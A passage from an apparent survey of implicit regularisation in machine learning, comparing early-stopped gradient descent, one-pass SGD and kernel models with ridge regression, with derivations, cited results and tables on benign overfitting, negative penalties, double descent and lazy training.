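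They also fitted a single ridge penalty at each checkpoint between step 1 and step 1,000, and it fell towards zero, as the formula predicts. A single penalty suits features like theirs because the eigenvalues all lie roughly between 0.8 and 1.2. Even so, after a training time of 5, the exact penalty is about 0.015 for an eigenvalue of 0.8 and 0.003 for an eigenvalue of 1.2.

Estimating Q from one real dataset would be harder. When Rudoler and colleagues resampled the examples of a single dataset instead of generating new labels, their estimate of Q from 100 runs was worse than a matrix of zeros unless the noise had a standard deviation above about 6.

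### Early stopping costs at most a constant factor

The two methods can shrink coefficients differently and still have the same test error. Suppose that each label is a fixed linear function of the features plus random noise of variance σ². The error of an estimated coefficient then has two parts: bias, from the share of the true coefficient that the method leaves out, and variance, from the share of the noise that it fits. Along one direction with s = λ = t = 1, gradient flow has less bias than ridge but more variance. Its squared bias is 0.14 times the squared true coefficient, compared with 0.25 times for ridge, and its variance is 0.40 σ²/n, compared with 0.25 σ²/n.

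Ali and colleagues turn this into a general bound with two inequalities for x = ts:

1. The share left over satisfies e^(−x) ≤ 1/(1 + x), so the bias of gradient flow is never larger than that of ridge at λ = 1/t.
2. The share fitted satisfies 1 − e^(−x) ≤ 1.30 · x/(1 + x), with the largest ratio near x = 1.8. Variance grows with the square of this share, so it is at most 1.69 times as large.

The total error of gradient flow is therefore at most 1.69 times that of ridge at every point on the path. This holds for any feature matrix and any true coefficients, whether the error is measured in the coefficients or in the predictions on the training inputs.

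Predictions on new inputs are harder to analyse because the population covariance matrix has different eigenvectors from the sample covariance matrix, so errors along different directions interact. For this case, Ali and colleagues proved the factor of 1.69 only on average over an isotropic prior, under which the true coefficient vector has no preferred direction. They left open whether a similar bound holds for each individual vector.

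With the best tuning for each method, the error of gradient flow under an isotropic prior is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 independent normal features, the ratio was 1.004 at the best settings. When Ali and colleagues paired solutions by norm instead of by λ = 1/t, the two errors differed by at most half a per cent along the whole path.

These figures show the ridge model at its best, partly because they assume an isotropic prior. Under that prior, ridge with the right λ is the best possible estimator for normal data, so gradient descent cannot beat it. If the signal is concentrated in certain directions, gradient descent can do better than ridge.

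### Gradient descent can beat every ridge penalty

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, removed the isotropic prior. They measured the excess risk, which is the test error on new inputs minus the error of the true coefficients. For every problem in a broad class, every sample size and every λ ≥ 0, they proved that some stopping time gives gradient descent an excess risk of at most a constant times that of ridge. This holds with high probability over the training inputs, under these assumptions:

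- The model is well specified, meaning that the average label for each input is exactly a linear function of the features, with noise of variance σ².
- After a change of coordinates that gives them equal variance and no correlation, the features are independent and subgaussian. Subgaussian variables have extreme values about as rarely as normal ones.
- The signal-to-noise ratio is bounded, so the variance of the true linear function is at most a fixed multiple of σ².
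- The step size is small enough for stable training.

The proof also averages over a prior on the true coefficients, but this prior allows any pattern of sizes across directions. The bound on the signal-to-noise ratio deals with problems that neither method can learn. There, gradient descent can stop at step zero, and its prediction of zero is at most a constant factor worse than ridge. The constant depends on the features and the signal-to-noise bound, and may exceed 1.69.

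Wu and colleagues give a short version of the argument for fixed training inputs. A direction is strong if its eigenvalue is above λ = 1/t and weak otherwise. Up to constant factors, ridge and gradient descent have the same variance, and they make the same error in the weak directions, where both leave out most of the signal. They differ only in the strong directions, where a true coefficient w_i with eigenvalue s_i contributes about λ²w_i²/s_i to the excess risk of ridge but only about s_i e^(−2ts_i) w_i² to that of gradient descent. A problem with most of its signal in strong directions therefore favours gradient descent. For random training inputs, the weak directions also add shrinkage, called the effective ridge, to both methods.

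The size of the advantage depends on how the eigenvalues and the signal are distributed, which statisticians describe with the (a, r) power-law class. The exponent a > 1 sets how fast the eigenvalues s_i fall, with s_i at most about i^(−a). The exponent r ≥ 0 sets how much the signal concentrates in strong directions, by requiring the sum of s_i^(1−2r) w_i² to stay below a constant. With r = 0 this only limits the signal's total variance. A larger r forces the coefficients w_i in weak directions to be smaller.

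Take a = 2 and r = 2, with noise of variance 1:

1. The number of eigenvalues i^(−2) above λ is about λ^(−1/2). Each strong direction adds about 1/n of variance, and the weak ones together add a similar amount, so the variance is about λ^(−1/2)/n for both methods.
2. In the strongest direction, where s is about 1, ridge leaves out a share of about λ and has a squared bias of about λ². The total λ² + λ^(−1/2)/n is smallest when λ is about n^(−2/5), which gives an excess risk of about n^(−4/5).
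3. Gradient descent has almost no bias in the strongest directions. What remains comes from eigenvalues near 1/t, and the condition on the signal limits it to about t^(−4). The total t^(−4) + t^(1/2)/n is smallest when t is about n^(2/9), which gives an excess risk of about n^(−8/9).

No method can guarantee a faster rate than n^(−8/9) across the whole class. Ridge does not reach this rate even when λ is chosen with full knowledge of the problem, because a λ small enough to remove the bias in the strongest direction lets in too much noise from the weak ones.

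For general a and r, gradient descent achieves the best possible rate, n^(−2ar/(1+2ar)). Ridge achieves it only for r up to 1. As r increases past 1, the problem gets easier but ridge's worst-case rate stays at n^(−2a/(1+2a)), an effect statisticians call saturation.

The gap grows as a power of n, but it is small at realistic sample sizes. For a = r = 2, the ratio between the two rates is n^(4/45), or about 3.4 for a million examples, ignoring constants. The ratio approaches n^(1/5), or about 16 for a million examples, as r grows without limit.

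The theorem does not cover negative values of λ, which are optimal for some overparameterised problems. Wu and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent would perform about as well as ridge regression in these cases if it took steps large enough to make the weights oscillate while the training loss still falls.

The assumption that the model is well specified is probably the most restrictive in practice, since a label is rarely an exact linear function of the features. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (Paik, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption for fixed training inputs and proves error bounds for ridge and early stopping that shrink at the same rate, about √(d/n) for d features. These are upper bounds, so the two methods' errors could still differ greatly on a particular problem.

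### A single pass of stochastic gradient descent

Networks usually train on small batches of examples, which adds randomness to every step. *The Implicit Regularization of Stochastic Gradient Flow for Least Squares* (Ali, Dobriban and Tibshirani, 2020) bounds how far this randomness can raise the excess risk above that of ridge at λ = 1/t. The bound can be computed from quantities such as the batch size, the step size and the number of steps.

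The comparison changes more if training uses each example only once. In *The Benefits of Implicit Regularization from SGD in Least Squares Problems*, Zou, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked how many examples stochastic gradient descent (SGD) needs to match ridge when it makes one pass through the data with a constant step size and averages the weights over the second half of the run.

A single pass of SGD over n examples limits the training time to n steps. The step size cannot safely exceed about one over the total variance of the features, so n steps cannot fit a direction whose eigenvalue is much smaller than the total variance divided by n. Ridge has no such limit, because λ can be arbitrarily small. Zou and colleagues give an example with two features, whose eigenvalues are 1 and 1/(100n), and put the whole signal in the weaker direction. Ridge with λ = 0 reaches an excess risk of about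 σ²/n from n examples, while SGD needs on the order of 100n examples to learn the weaker coefficient.

In the opposite kind of problem, the signal lies in one strong direction with s = 1, and noise enters through many weak directions whose squared eigenvalues add up to about 1. The squared bias of ridge is about λ² and its variance is about 1/(nλ²). Their product is about 1/n, so their sum is at least about 2/√n for every λ. SGD with a total training time of log n removes nearly all of the bias and has a variance of about (log n)²/n. Apart from logarithmic factors, ridge needs about n² examples to match SGD trained on n.

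Zou and colleagues proved that, when ridge has n examples, SGD with (log n)² times as many does as well as ridge with any penalty, up to a constant factor. This holds if the features are normally distributed, the eigenvalues fall no faster than 1/i, the number of features is at most proportional to n, and the signal-to-noise ratio is constant. In experiments with 200 features and careful tuning of both methods, SGD needed at most a roughly constant multiple of the examples that ridge needed. When the true coefficients fell off like i^(−10), so that nearly all of the signal was in the leading directions, ridge needed far more examples than SGD.

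Wu and colleagues also place one-pass SGD in the power-law class. These are the worst-case rates for a = 2, without logarithmic factors:

| Signal exponent r | Gradient descent | Ridge | One-pass SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | n^(−0.29) | n^(−0.29) | n^(−0.20) |
| 1 | n^(−0.80) | n^(−0.80) | n^(−0.80) |
| 2 | n^(−0.89) | n^(−0.80) | n^(−0.89) |

SGD has higher error than ridge if much of the signal is in weak directions, because one pass is too short to fit them. It has lower error if the signal is concentrated in strong directions, because ridge shrinks the coefficients there too much.

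Full-batch gradient descent has the best rate in every row, but it does not beat SGD on every problem. Wu and colleagues constructed a problem with at least n² features, in which the signal lies along a single direction of variance n^(−0.9) and the remaining variance is spread evenly over the others. The excess risk of gradient descent is at least of order n^(−0.2) for every stopping time, while that of SGD is at most of order (log n)/n. With so many weak directions, the effective ridge is about 1/n, which is large enough to shrink the signal, and full-batch training cannot remove this ridge however long it runs. If the eigenvalues fall quickly and without a long flat tail, as in an exact power law, gradient descent is never worse than SGD by more than a constant factor.

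### Which ridge results carry over to gradient descent

The theorem of Wu and colleagues transfers upper bounds on excess risk in one direction, from ridge regression to gradient descent. Under their assumptions, a bound for ridge also holds, up to a constant, for gradient descent with a suitable stopping time. A theorist who proves that ridge generalises well on a linear problem satisfying those assumptions can therefore conclude that suitably stopped gradient descent does too, without a penalty.

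A lower bound on the error of ridge regression does not carry over to gradient descent. For a = r = 2, the best possible ridge error falls no faster than n^(−4/5), but the error of gradient descent can fall faster. The ridge model correctly predicts which directions training fits first and how longer training trades bias for variance, but it understates how completely training fits the strong directions. The mistake is largest when the signal lies mostly in those directions, and these are also the easiest problems to learn.

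The comparison also relies on the eigenvectors of the input covariance matrix staying fixed during training. This holds in a linear model, so the coefficient along each eigenvector approaches its least-squares value at a constant exponential rate. In a network that changes its internal features, the corresponding directions and rates can both change.

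## Interpolating regression: the ridge that the data supply

A model interpolates if it fits every training label exactly, including the noise. Gradient descent run to convergence does this in overparameterised linear regression, because it reaches the minimum-norm solution. Such a fit can still predict well if the inputs vary slightly in a very large number of directions. These directions absorb the noise and shrink the coefficients along the directions in which the inputs vary more, as a ridge penalty does.

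### Why weak directions act as a penalty

Suppose the input covariance matrix has a few large eigenvalues and very many small ones, and let T be the sum of the small ones. The minimum-norm solution then works as follows:

1. The weak part of each training input is a vector of squared length about T. The weak parts of two different inputs are nearly at right angles, because the products of their many small components average out.
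2. Let rᵢ be the part of label i that the strong coefficients leave unexplained. The model can add exactly rᵢ to its prediction for example i by moving its weights along that example's weak part, which hardly changes its other predictions. Doing this for every example costs a squared norm of about Σrᵢ²/T.
3. The minimum-norm solution therefore minimises ‖w‖² + Σrᵢ²/T, where w now holds only the strong coefficients. Multiplying by T/n gives (1/n)Σrᵢ² + (T/n)‖w‖².

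The last expression is the objective of ridge regression on the strong features alone, with a penalty of T/n. An explicit penalty λ on the mean squared error adds to it, so the effective ridge is

λ + T/n.

The approximation requires every weak eigenvalue to be small compared with the effective ridge.

The memorised noise does little harm because the weak part of a new input is also nearly at right angles to the weak parts of the training inputs. With n training examples and m weak directions of equal variance, the noise stored in those directions adds about σ²n/m to the test error, where σ² is the variance of the label noise. With 100 examples and a million weak directions, that is about 0.0001σ².

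Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, proved that adding random features is equivalent to a ridge penalty in the limit. They added q columns of random numbers, with a total variance equal to a chosen ridge, to an arbitrary regression problem and took the minimum-norm fit. As q grows, the coefficients of the original features and the predictions both converge to those of ridge regression. In a simulation with 64 examples and 50 real features, the error rose as the total number of features approached 64, then fell. About 200 random columns were enough to come very close to the ridge result.

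### When fitting the noise is harmless

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the minimum-norm solution predicts almost as well as the true coefficients. They call this benign overfitting. It occurs if three conditions hold increasingly well as the number of examples n grows:

- The total variance of the features is small compared with n times the largest eigenvalue. The effective ridge is then too weak to distort the strongest direction much.
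- The number of strong directions, k, is small compared with n. Noise in these directions goes straight into the predictions and costs about σ²k/n.
- The effective number of weak directions, R, is large compared with n. R is the square of the sum of the weak eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, so it equals the plain count if they are all the same. Noise stored here costs about σ²n/R.

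The two noise costs are tight up to constant factors.

Few fixed covariance matrices meet all three conditions. If the eigenvalues fall like i^(−a) with a > 1, the sum of those beyond the i-th is only about i/(a − 1) times the i-th eigenvalue. That sum exceeds n times the i-th eigenvalue only when i is of order n, which leaves too many strong directions. The error due to noise therefore stays above a constant fraction of σ². In infinitely many dimensions, the eigenvalues must fall almost as slowly as 1/i and still have a finite sum, as 1/(i ln² i) does. Benign overfitting is much easier to obtain if the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than n. A small, equal amount of variance in every direction is then enough, provided that its total is small compared with n but not exponentially small.

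Bartlett and colleagues assume that the features are independent after a change of coordinates, and they point out that the kernel features of a very wide network violate this. Tsigler and Bartlett dropped the assumption for their main upper bound, which covers some kernel models, such as polynomial kernels on bounded data.

### A signal that no stopping time recovers

The ridge from the weak directions can also be too strong, as in the problem that Wu and colleagues constructed to make gradient descent do worse than one-pass SGD. In that problem, a signal of variance 1 lies along one direction of variance n^(−0.9). The weak directions have a total variance of about 1, so they supply an effective ridge of about 1/n.

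At n = 10,000 the strong eigenvalue is 0.000251 and the effective ridge is 0.0001. The fit recovers 0.000251/0.000351, or about 72 per cent, of the true coefficient. The weak directions therefore shrink the coefficient by about 28 per cent, and this shrinkage alone adds an excess risk of about 0.28², or 8 per cent of the signal's variance.

Stopping gradient descent at a different time does not help. Each step reduces the training error partly by raising the strong coefficient and partly by memorising the examples through their weak parts, in a ratio of 0.000251 to 0.0001 throughout training. When the training error reaches zero, memorisation has fitted 28 per cent of the signal, and that part does not carry over to new inputs. The strong coefficient is even smaller earlier in training. These effects occur even if the labels contain no noise.

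The lost share is 1/(1 + n^0.1), so it falls below 10 per cent only when n exceeds about 3.5 billion examples. Its square gives the n^(−0.2) limit on the excess risk of gradient descent. One-pass SGD avoids this limit and reaches (log n)/n because it sees each example only once. What it memorises about one example cannot replace the signal in predicting the next, so the remaining error keeps pushing the strong coefficient towards its true value.

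These rates describe extremely large samples. At n = 10,000, the small and shrinking step sizes in the theorem would leave about 87 per cent of the strong coefficient unlearned, three times as much as full-batch training leaves. A constant step size of 1, which is stable on this problem, would leave about 8 per cent.

### Why the best penalty can be zero or negative

If the data already supply more ridge than the problem needs, any positive penalty makes the predictions worse and a negative one can improve them. In the example above with n = 10,000, d = n² and noise of variance 1, setting λ = −0.8/n reduces the effective ridge from 1/n to 0.2/n. The lost share of the signal falls from 28 to 7 per cent, and the excess risk from about 0.08 to about 0.008. Reducing the effective ridge much further increases the risk, because the noise stored in the weak directions grows as the ridge approaches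 zero.

If the penalty is negative and there are more features than examples, the penalised loss has no minimum. The weights can grow without limit in directions that do not affect the training predictions, and the loss keeps falling as they do. Statisticians therefore define the estimator by the closed form w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y, which still makes sense as long as XXᵀ + nλI has only positive eigenvalues.

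Kobak and colleagues found the effect in real data. They predicted ten clinical measurements of 64 rats from liver gene activity. With 50 randomly chosen genes, the cross-validated error had a clear minimum at a positive penalty. With all 3,116 genes, the smallest penalty they tried was best for five of the ten measurements and close to best for four others.

They then simulated 64 examples with 1,000 positively correlated features, where the signal lay along the strongest direction. The best penalty was −150 on the sum of squared errors, or −2.3 on the mean. The 999 weak directions each had variance 1 and together supplied a ridge of about 15.6 on the mean scale, so the best penalty cancelled about a seventh of it. In a test on 64 MNIST images with 2,000 random features, the best penalty on the sum was about −80. This average covers 80 of 100 training sets and excludes the other 20, which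 had a small singular value that made the error extremely large at some negative penalties.

Earlier proofs that the best ridge is always positive assumed either that the inputs vary equally in all directions or that the true coefficients point in a random direction. A negative ridge helps if the signal lies in the strong directions, as in the simulation of Kobak and colleagues. Tsigler and Bartlett add the conditions that there are few strong directions, a long flat tail of weak ones and little noise. Their upper bound on the error with a negative ridge can then be below their lower bound on the error with a ridge of zero.

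For data with extra noise features, *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) gives the best explicit penalty as approximately the ridge that the real features would need on their own minus the ridge that the noise features supply. The first term is d₀σ²/‖w*‖², where d₀ is the number of real features and w* is the vector of their true coefficients. If the real features need 50 and the noise features supply 80, the best penalty is about −30. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) also reports that a vanishing or negative penalty can help in certain two-layer neural networks.

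*Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (Timmermans and Alvarez, 2026) derives an equation for the best penalty in terms of the noise level and the direction of the signal. Its solution is positive whenever there is noise, because the equation is based on error at the training inputs, where memorised signal counts as correctly fitted. The equation therefore does not account for the damage done by the ridge from the weak directions, which occurs only on new inputs.

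*A Ridge Too Far* (Kim and Oh, 2025) studies negative penalties in small regressions that do not interpolate. In these regressions, a negative penalty enlarges the coefficients, most in the weak directions, where the eigenvalues are small. With λ = −0.05, the coefficient doubles at an eigenvalue of 0.1 but grows by only 5 per cent at an eigenvalue of 1. This helps in their setting if an already conservative model has suppressed signal in the weak directions. A negative optimal penalty therefore does not by itself show where the signal lies.

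### Double descent

The same formulas account for double descent, a pattern in which test error falls as a model grows, rises to a peak where the model can only just fit the training data, and then falls again. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, show that a well-chosen ridge removes the peak in linear regression with independent normal features of equal variance. The expected error is a sum with one term for each singular value g of the matrix of training inputs. For a penalty λ on the sum of squared errors, the term is

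(‖w*‖²λ²/d + σ²g²) / (g² + λ)².

Without a penalty, each nonzero singular value g contributes σ²/g² to the error. When the number of examples is close to the number of features, some singular values are close to zero, and their terms become very large. The best penalty, λ = dσ²/‖w*‖², reduces each term to σ²/(g² + λ), which cannot exceed ‖w*‖²/d.

Nakkiran and colleagues plot a case with d = 500, σ = 0.5 and ‖w*‖ = 1, where the best penalty is 125. A singular value of 0.1 would contribute 25 to the error without a penalty but only 0.002 with it. An extra example cannot lower the singular values, so the error of the tuned model never increases with more data, for any true coefficient vector and any sample size. A similar theorem covers models that grow by using more random projections of the input.

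Experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues with random-feature classifiers and convolutional networks also showed that a tuned penalty can remove the peak. But the guarantee does not hold for all data. They constructed a problem with non-normal inputs and input-dependent noise in which more data makes even tuned ridge regression perform worse.

In the interpolating regime, low-variance directions in the data act partly like a ridge penalty. As the number of features grows well beyond the number of examples, the combined variance of these directions lifts the smallest singular values of the data matrix away from zero. In a simulation by Kobak and colleagues with correlated features, tuned ridge regression had no peak in test error, and its advantage over the minimum-norm solution disappeared as more features were added.

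### The ridge from a finite number of random features

A limited model width also produces an effective ridge. A random-feature model computes a fixed set of randomly drawn functions of the input and fits only their coefficients. With infinitely many features it becomes kernel ridge regression. Jacot, Simsek and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models*, held the training data fixed and averaged the predictions over many draws of P random features. The average is close to the prediction of kernel ridge regression with a larger penalty μ, which solves

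μ = λ + (μ/P) Σ dᵢ/(μ + dᵢ).

Here λ is the explicit penalty, and the dᵢ are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix K, which holds the similarities among the training inputs. The sum on the right measures how many directions the kernel model effectively fits. With λ = 0 and fewer features than examples, this number must equal P, the number of features, so μ rises until it does.

If all the eigenvalues equal 1, the equation has these solutions:

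| Features per training example | μ for λ = 0 | μ for λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.11 |

Without an explicit penalty, the extra ridge disappears once there are at least as many features as examples, but with one it shrinks only gradually as the model gets wider. To match a kernel model with a given ridge, a random-feature model therefore needs a penalty smaller than that ridge.

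Individual random-feature models vary around their average, and Jacot and colleagues show that this variance grows with the rate at which μ changes with λ. With one feature per example, the rate becomes infinite as λ goes to zero, which may explain the double-descent peak. In their tests on 100 MNIST images of the digits 7 and 9, the average random-feature model and the matching kernel model had almost identical test errors, even with few features.

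### What a fitted ridge coefficient contains

Theorists who model a trained network as ridge regression usually choose the ridge coefficient that best reproduces the network's predictions. This coefficient combines the explicit penalty with contributions from the data, the width of the model and the training procedure. For gradient descent on a linear model, the bounds of Wu and colleagues contain an effective ridge of 1/t + T/n, where t is the training time, n is the number of examples and T/n is the data's contribution. In their example with 10,000 data points, the effective ridge is 0.0002 whether training stops at t = 10,000 without a penalty or runs to convergence with an explicit penalty of 0.0001.

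The data's contribution to the effective ridge falls as 1/n if the covariance stays the same, the contribution from early stopping falls as 1/t, and the contribution from a finite number of random features falls as the model gets wider. If the modeller fits a ridge of 0.0002 to the early-stopped model and then quadruples the training set at the same training time, the correct value becomes 0.000125, so the old coefficient would be 60 per cent too large. A model whose best explicit penalty is zero may still be strongly regularised, because the data or the training procedure may already supply enough ridge.

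## Very wide networks as kernel ridge regression

The results on linear regression carry over to a very wide network if its weights barely move in training. The network's output is almost linear in the weights over such a short distance, even though it is a complicated function of the input.

### The linearised network

Let f(x; θ) be the output of a network with weights θ, and let θ₀ be the initial weights. The first-order Taylor expansion around θ₀ is the linearised network:

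f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + g(x)·(θ − θ₀).

The vector g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at θ₀. Its entries give the rate at which the output for x changes as each weight moves. These entries stay fixed during training, so f_lin is a linear model with features g(x) and coefficients θ − θ₀. The inner product of two feature vectors is the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = g(x)·g(x′).

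If K(x, x′) is large, a training step on x′ also changes the output for x a lot.

With squared loss, training the linearised network is linear regression:

1. Subtract the initial outputs from the labels, which leaves the residuals rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ₀).
2. The coefficients θ − θ₀ start at zero, so gradient descent run to convergence reaches the minimum-norm solution. Of all the weights with which the linearised network fits the data, these are the closest to θ₀.
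3. The prediction for a new input is f(x; θ₀) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹r, where K now also stands for the matrix of similarities among the training inputs and k(x) holds the similarities between x and each of them. This is ridgeless kernel regression.
4. If training stops at time t, the result is close to kernel ridge regression with λ = 1/t, which replaces K⁻¹ with (K + nλI)⁻¹.

The formulas for early stopping and ridge are the same as in linear regression, but with the eigenvalues of K/n, so the two methods again differ mainly in the strong directions.

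### When the linear approximation holds

A network with two weights shows what makes the approximation accurate. Let f(x) = α(ab − 1)x, with a = b = 1 at the start, so that the initial output is zero. The constant α sets the output scale. With one training example, x = 1 and label 3, gradient flow ends at these weights:

| Output scale α | a and b in the network | a and b in the linearised network | Growth of the tangent kernel during training |
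|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 2.500 | 4-fold |
| 10 | 1.140 | 1.150 | 1.3-fold |
| 100 | 1.0149 | 1.0150 | 1.03-fold |

At a large output scale, a tiny change in the weights is enough to fit the label, and the gradient hardly changes along the way. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named this behaviour lazy training. They proved that, for any smooth model with zero initial output and a fixed training time, the distance the weights move shrinks like 1/α, and so does the gap between the outputs of the model and its linearisation. For squared loss, training is lazy if this ratio is much smaller than 1:

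(distance from initial outputs to labels) × (curvature of the output in the weights) / (slope of the output in the weights)².

In the example the ratio is 1.5/α. The opposite of lazy training is rich training, in which the network's internal features change.

Width affects this ratio. For a network with one hidden layer of m units, whose summed contributions are multiplied by c, Chizat and colleagues bound the average ratio by a constant times 1/√m + 1/(mc). The usual choice, c = 1/√m, makes both terms shrink as the network gets wider, so training becomes lazy. With c = 1/m, the second term stays constant, and the hidden units keep moving however many there are. An infinitely wide network is therefore not always a kernel method. In their 2026 survey, Simon and colleagues say it is now widely accepted that such networks can learn features, and they suggest that the fixed-kernel limit is not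 the right one to study.

### The output-scale experiment

Chizat and colleagues compared lazy and rich training by having a student network with one hidden layer of ReLU units learn to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network with three hidden units. They varied the size of the student's initial weights, which also varies the output scale because the output of such a network grows with the square of its weights. They arranged the initial units in cancelling pairs to keep the initial output at zero.

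With 15 training points in two dimensions and 20 student units, the training loss fell almost to zero at both small and large scales. At the small scale, the student's units turned towards the three directions of the teacher's units. At the large scale, they barely moved, and the student fitted the points without learning those directions.

With 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions and 50 student units, the test loss rose with the initial scale until it levelled off at the loss of the linearised model. Chizat and colleagues also recorded the lowest test loss reached during training, to rule out a lack of early stopping as the cause.

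Simon and colleagues reproduced the two-dimensional experiment with 200 student units and changed the output multiplier directly. With a multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the teacher's directions. With a multiplier of 30, the weights barely moved, but the loss still fell.

Lazy training also did much worse on real images. On CIFAR-10, a widened linearised VGG-11 (a convolutional network) classified 61.7 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 89.7 per cent for the ordinary version. Differences in features may not explain the whole gap, because the linearised network classified only 61.0 per cent of its own training images correctly. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that many eigenvalues of the network's kernel are so small that gradient descent makes almost no progress in the corresponding directions.

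### Test error from the kernel's eigenvalues

For a fixed kernel, theorists can predict the test error itself instead of only bounding it. They break the target function into the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are patterns over the inputs that kernel regression learns separately, each at a speed set by its eigenvalue sᵢ. Let vᵢ be the target's coefficient on eigenfunction i, σ² the variance of the label noise and λ the explicit ridge. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, give these formulas, here with the ridge on the mean squared error:

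κ = λ + (κ/n) Σ sᵢ/(sᵢ + κ)

Lᵢ = sᵢ/(sᵢ + κ)

test error = (Σ (1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + σ²) · n/(n − Σ Lᵢ²).

Here κ is the effective ridge. It reduces to λ + T/n, the expression from interpolating regression, if there are few strong eigenvalues and the others, with sum T, are all much smaller than κ. Lᵢ is the average share of the target's coefficient on the i-th eigenfunction that the fit recovers, and it is larger for eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues. Without an explicit ridge, these shares add up to exactly n, the number of training examples. A positive ridge lowers the total.

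Suppose a kernel has one eigenvalue of 1 and a thousand of 0.001, and is fitted to ten noiseless examples with no explicit ridge. The effective ridge is 0.109. If the target is the strong eigenfunction, the fit recovers 90 per cent of it and the test error is about 1 per cent of the target's variance. If the target is one of the weak eigenfunctions, the fit recovers under 1 per cent of it and the error is about 108 per cent, which is worse than always predicting zero. Generalisation therefore depends on the target as well as the kernel's eigenvalues.

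The derivation replaces the kernel's features with independent Gaussian ones, so it is not rigorous. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, reached an equivalent formula with methods from statistical physics and tested it on real images. They used the tangent kernel of a two-layer network to separate the MNIST digits 0 and 1, and then 8 and 9. The kernel had similar eigenvalues on both tasks, but the error fell faster for 0 and 1 because more of that target lay in the leading eigenfunctions. The formula closely matched both measured error curves, and it was also accurate for a Gaussian kernel on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

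The predictions held over a narrower range for trained networks. Canatar and colleagues trained a network with 50,000 hidden units on a linear target in 25 dimensions. It matched the tangent kernel up to a certain number of examples, beyond which its finite width began to matter. Simon, Dickens and colleagues found that the predictions agreed well with results from networks with four hidden layers of 500 units, both on two-class subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on artificial problems. In one experiment the formula still worked for layers of only 20 units.

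The formula also links a network's architecture to the amount of implicit regularisation. Canatar and colleagues calculated the tangent kernels of ReLU networks for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. The eigenvalues fell more slowly in deeper networks, which gave them a larger effective ridge while learning the simplest patterns.

*The Eigenlearning Framework* uses the match between ridge and training time to explain the deep bootstrap, the observation that networks trained on small and large datasets have nearly the same test error after the same number of steps, until the small dataset has been fitted. In the kernel model, with λ = 1/t, the effective ridge early in training is about 1/t regardless of the number of examples. Later it settles at a value determined by the data, and more training makes no difference. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and kernel ridge regression on a two-class version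 of MNIST gave error curves of the same shape, but the comparison is qualitative because the datasets differ.

### Predictions with the features of real networks

The tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network is an idealisation, but the gradient features of any finite network can be computed at its current weights. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, did this for ResNets with 18 to 101 layers, most of them pretrained on ImageNet, and ran kernel ridge regression on the features. They estimated its test error from the training data alone, using a formula from 1978 called generalised cross-validation:

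estimated test error = training error / (average of λ/(λ + ŝᵢ))².

The ŝᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n, and each term λ/(λ + ŝᵢ) is the share of the labels that ridge leaves unfitted along one eigenvector. The formula corrects the training error for how much the model was able to fit. Wei and colleagues varied the ridge and the number of examples, and over 90 per cent of the predictions were within 0.09 of the true error, in both absolute and relative terms. The table shows how well three kinds of estimate correlated with the true error:

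| Dataset and network | Generalised cross-validation | Eigenvalues only | Norm of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 with random weights | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-18 | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained ResNet-34 | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 |
| Flowers-102, pretrained ResNet-50 | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 |
| Food-101, pretrained ResNet-101 | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 |

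The norm's correlation with generalisation had the wrong sign on every dataset. As in minimum-norm linear regression, the norm grows as more data reveal more of the target function, which has a very large norm in these features.

Wei and colleagues also used the kernel model to study pretraining. The eigenvalues of the pretrained kernels fell more slowly than those of random networks, so the pretrained features had more effective dimensions, although one might expect pretraining to simplify them. The pretrained features generalised better because the labels were more concentrated in the leading eigenfunctions. From the decay rates of the eigenvalues and of the labels' components along the eigenfunctions, Wei and colleagues estimated how fast the error of a well-tuned ridge regression falls with more data. For the pretrained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, they predicted that the error would fall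 like n^(−0.128), and the measured exponent was −0.124.

These predictions of how kernel ridge regression generalises on a network's features are very accurate, but they do not cover the error of the network itself after ordinary training, which also changes the features.

### Finite and infinite networks compared

In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) compared networks with their infinitely wide limits on CIFAR-10. They tested a fully connected network and two convolutional networks, one of which averages its final features over all image positions (pooling). The table gives test accuracy in per cent for finite networks trained with small learning rates and the weight scaling standard in kernel theory, and for kernels with a tuned ridge.

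| Architecture | Finite, no penalty | Finite, L2 penalty | Finite, L2 penalty and early stopping | Infinite, tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 58.3 |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 60.7 | 61.3 | 75.9 | 66.8 |
| Convolutional, pooling | 80.6 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 77.0 |

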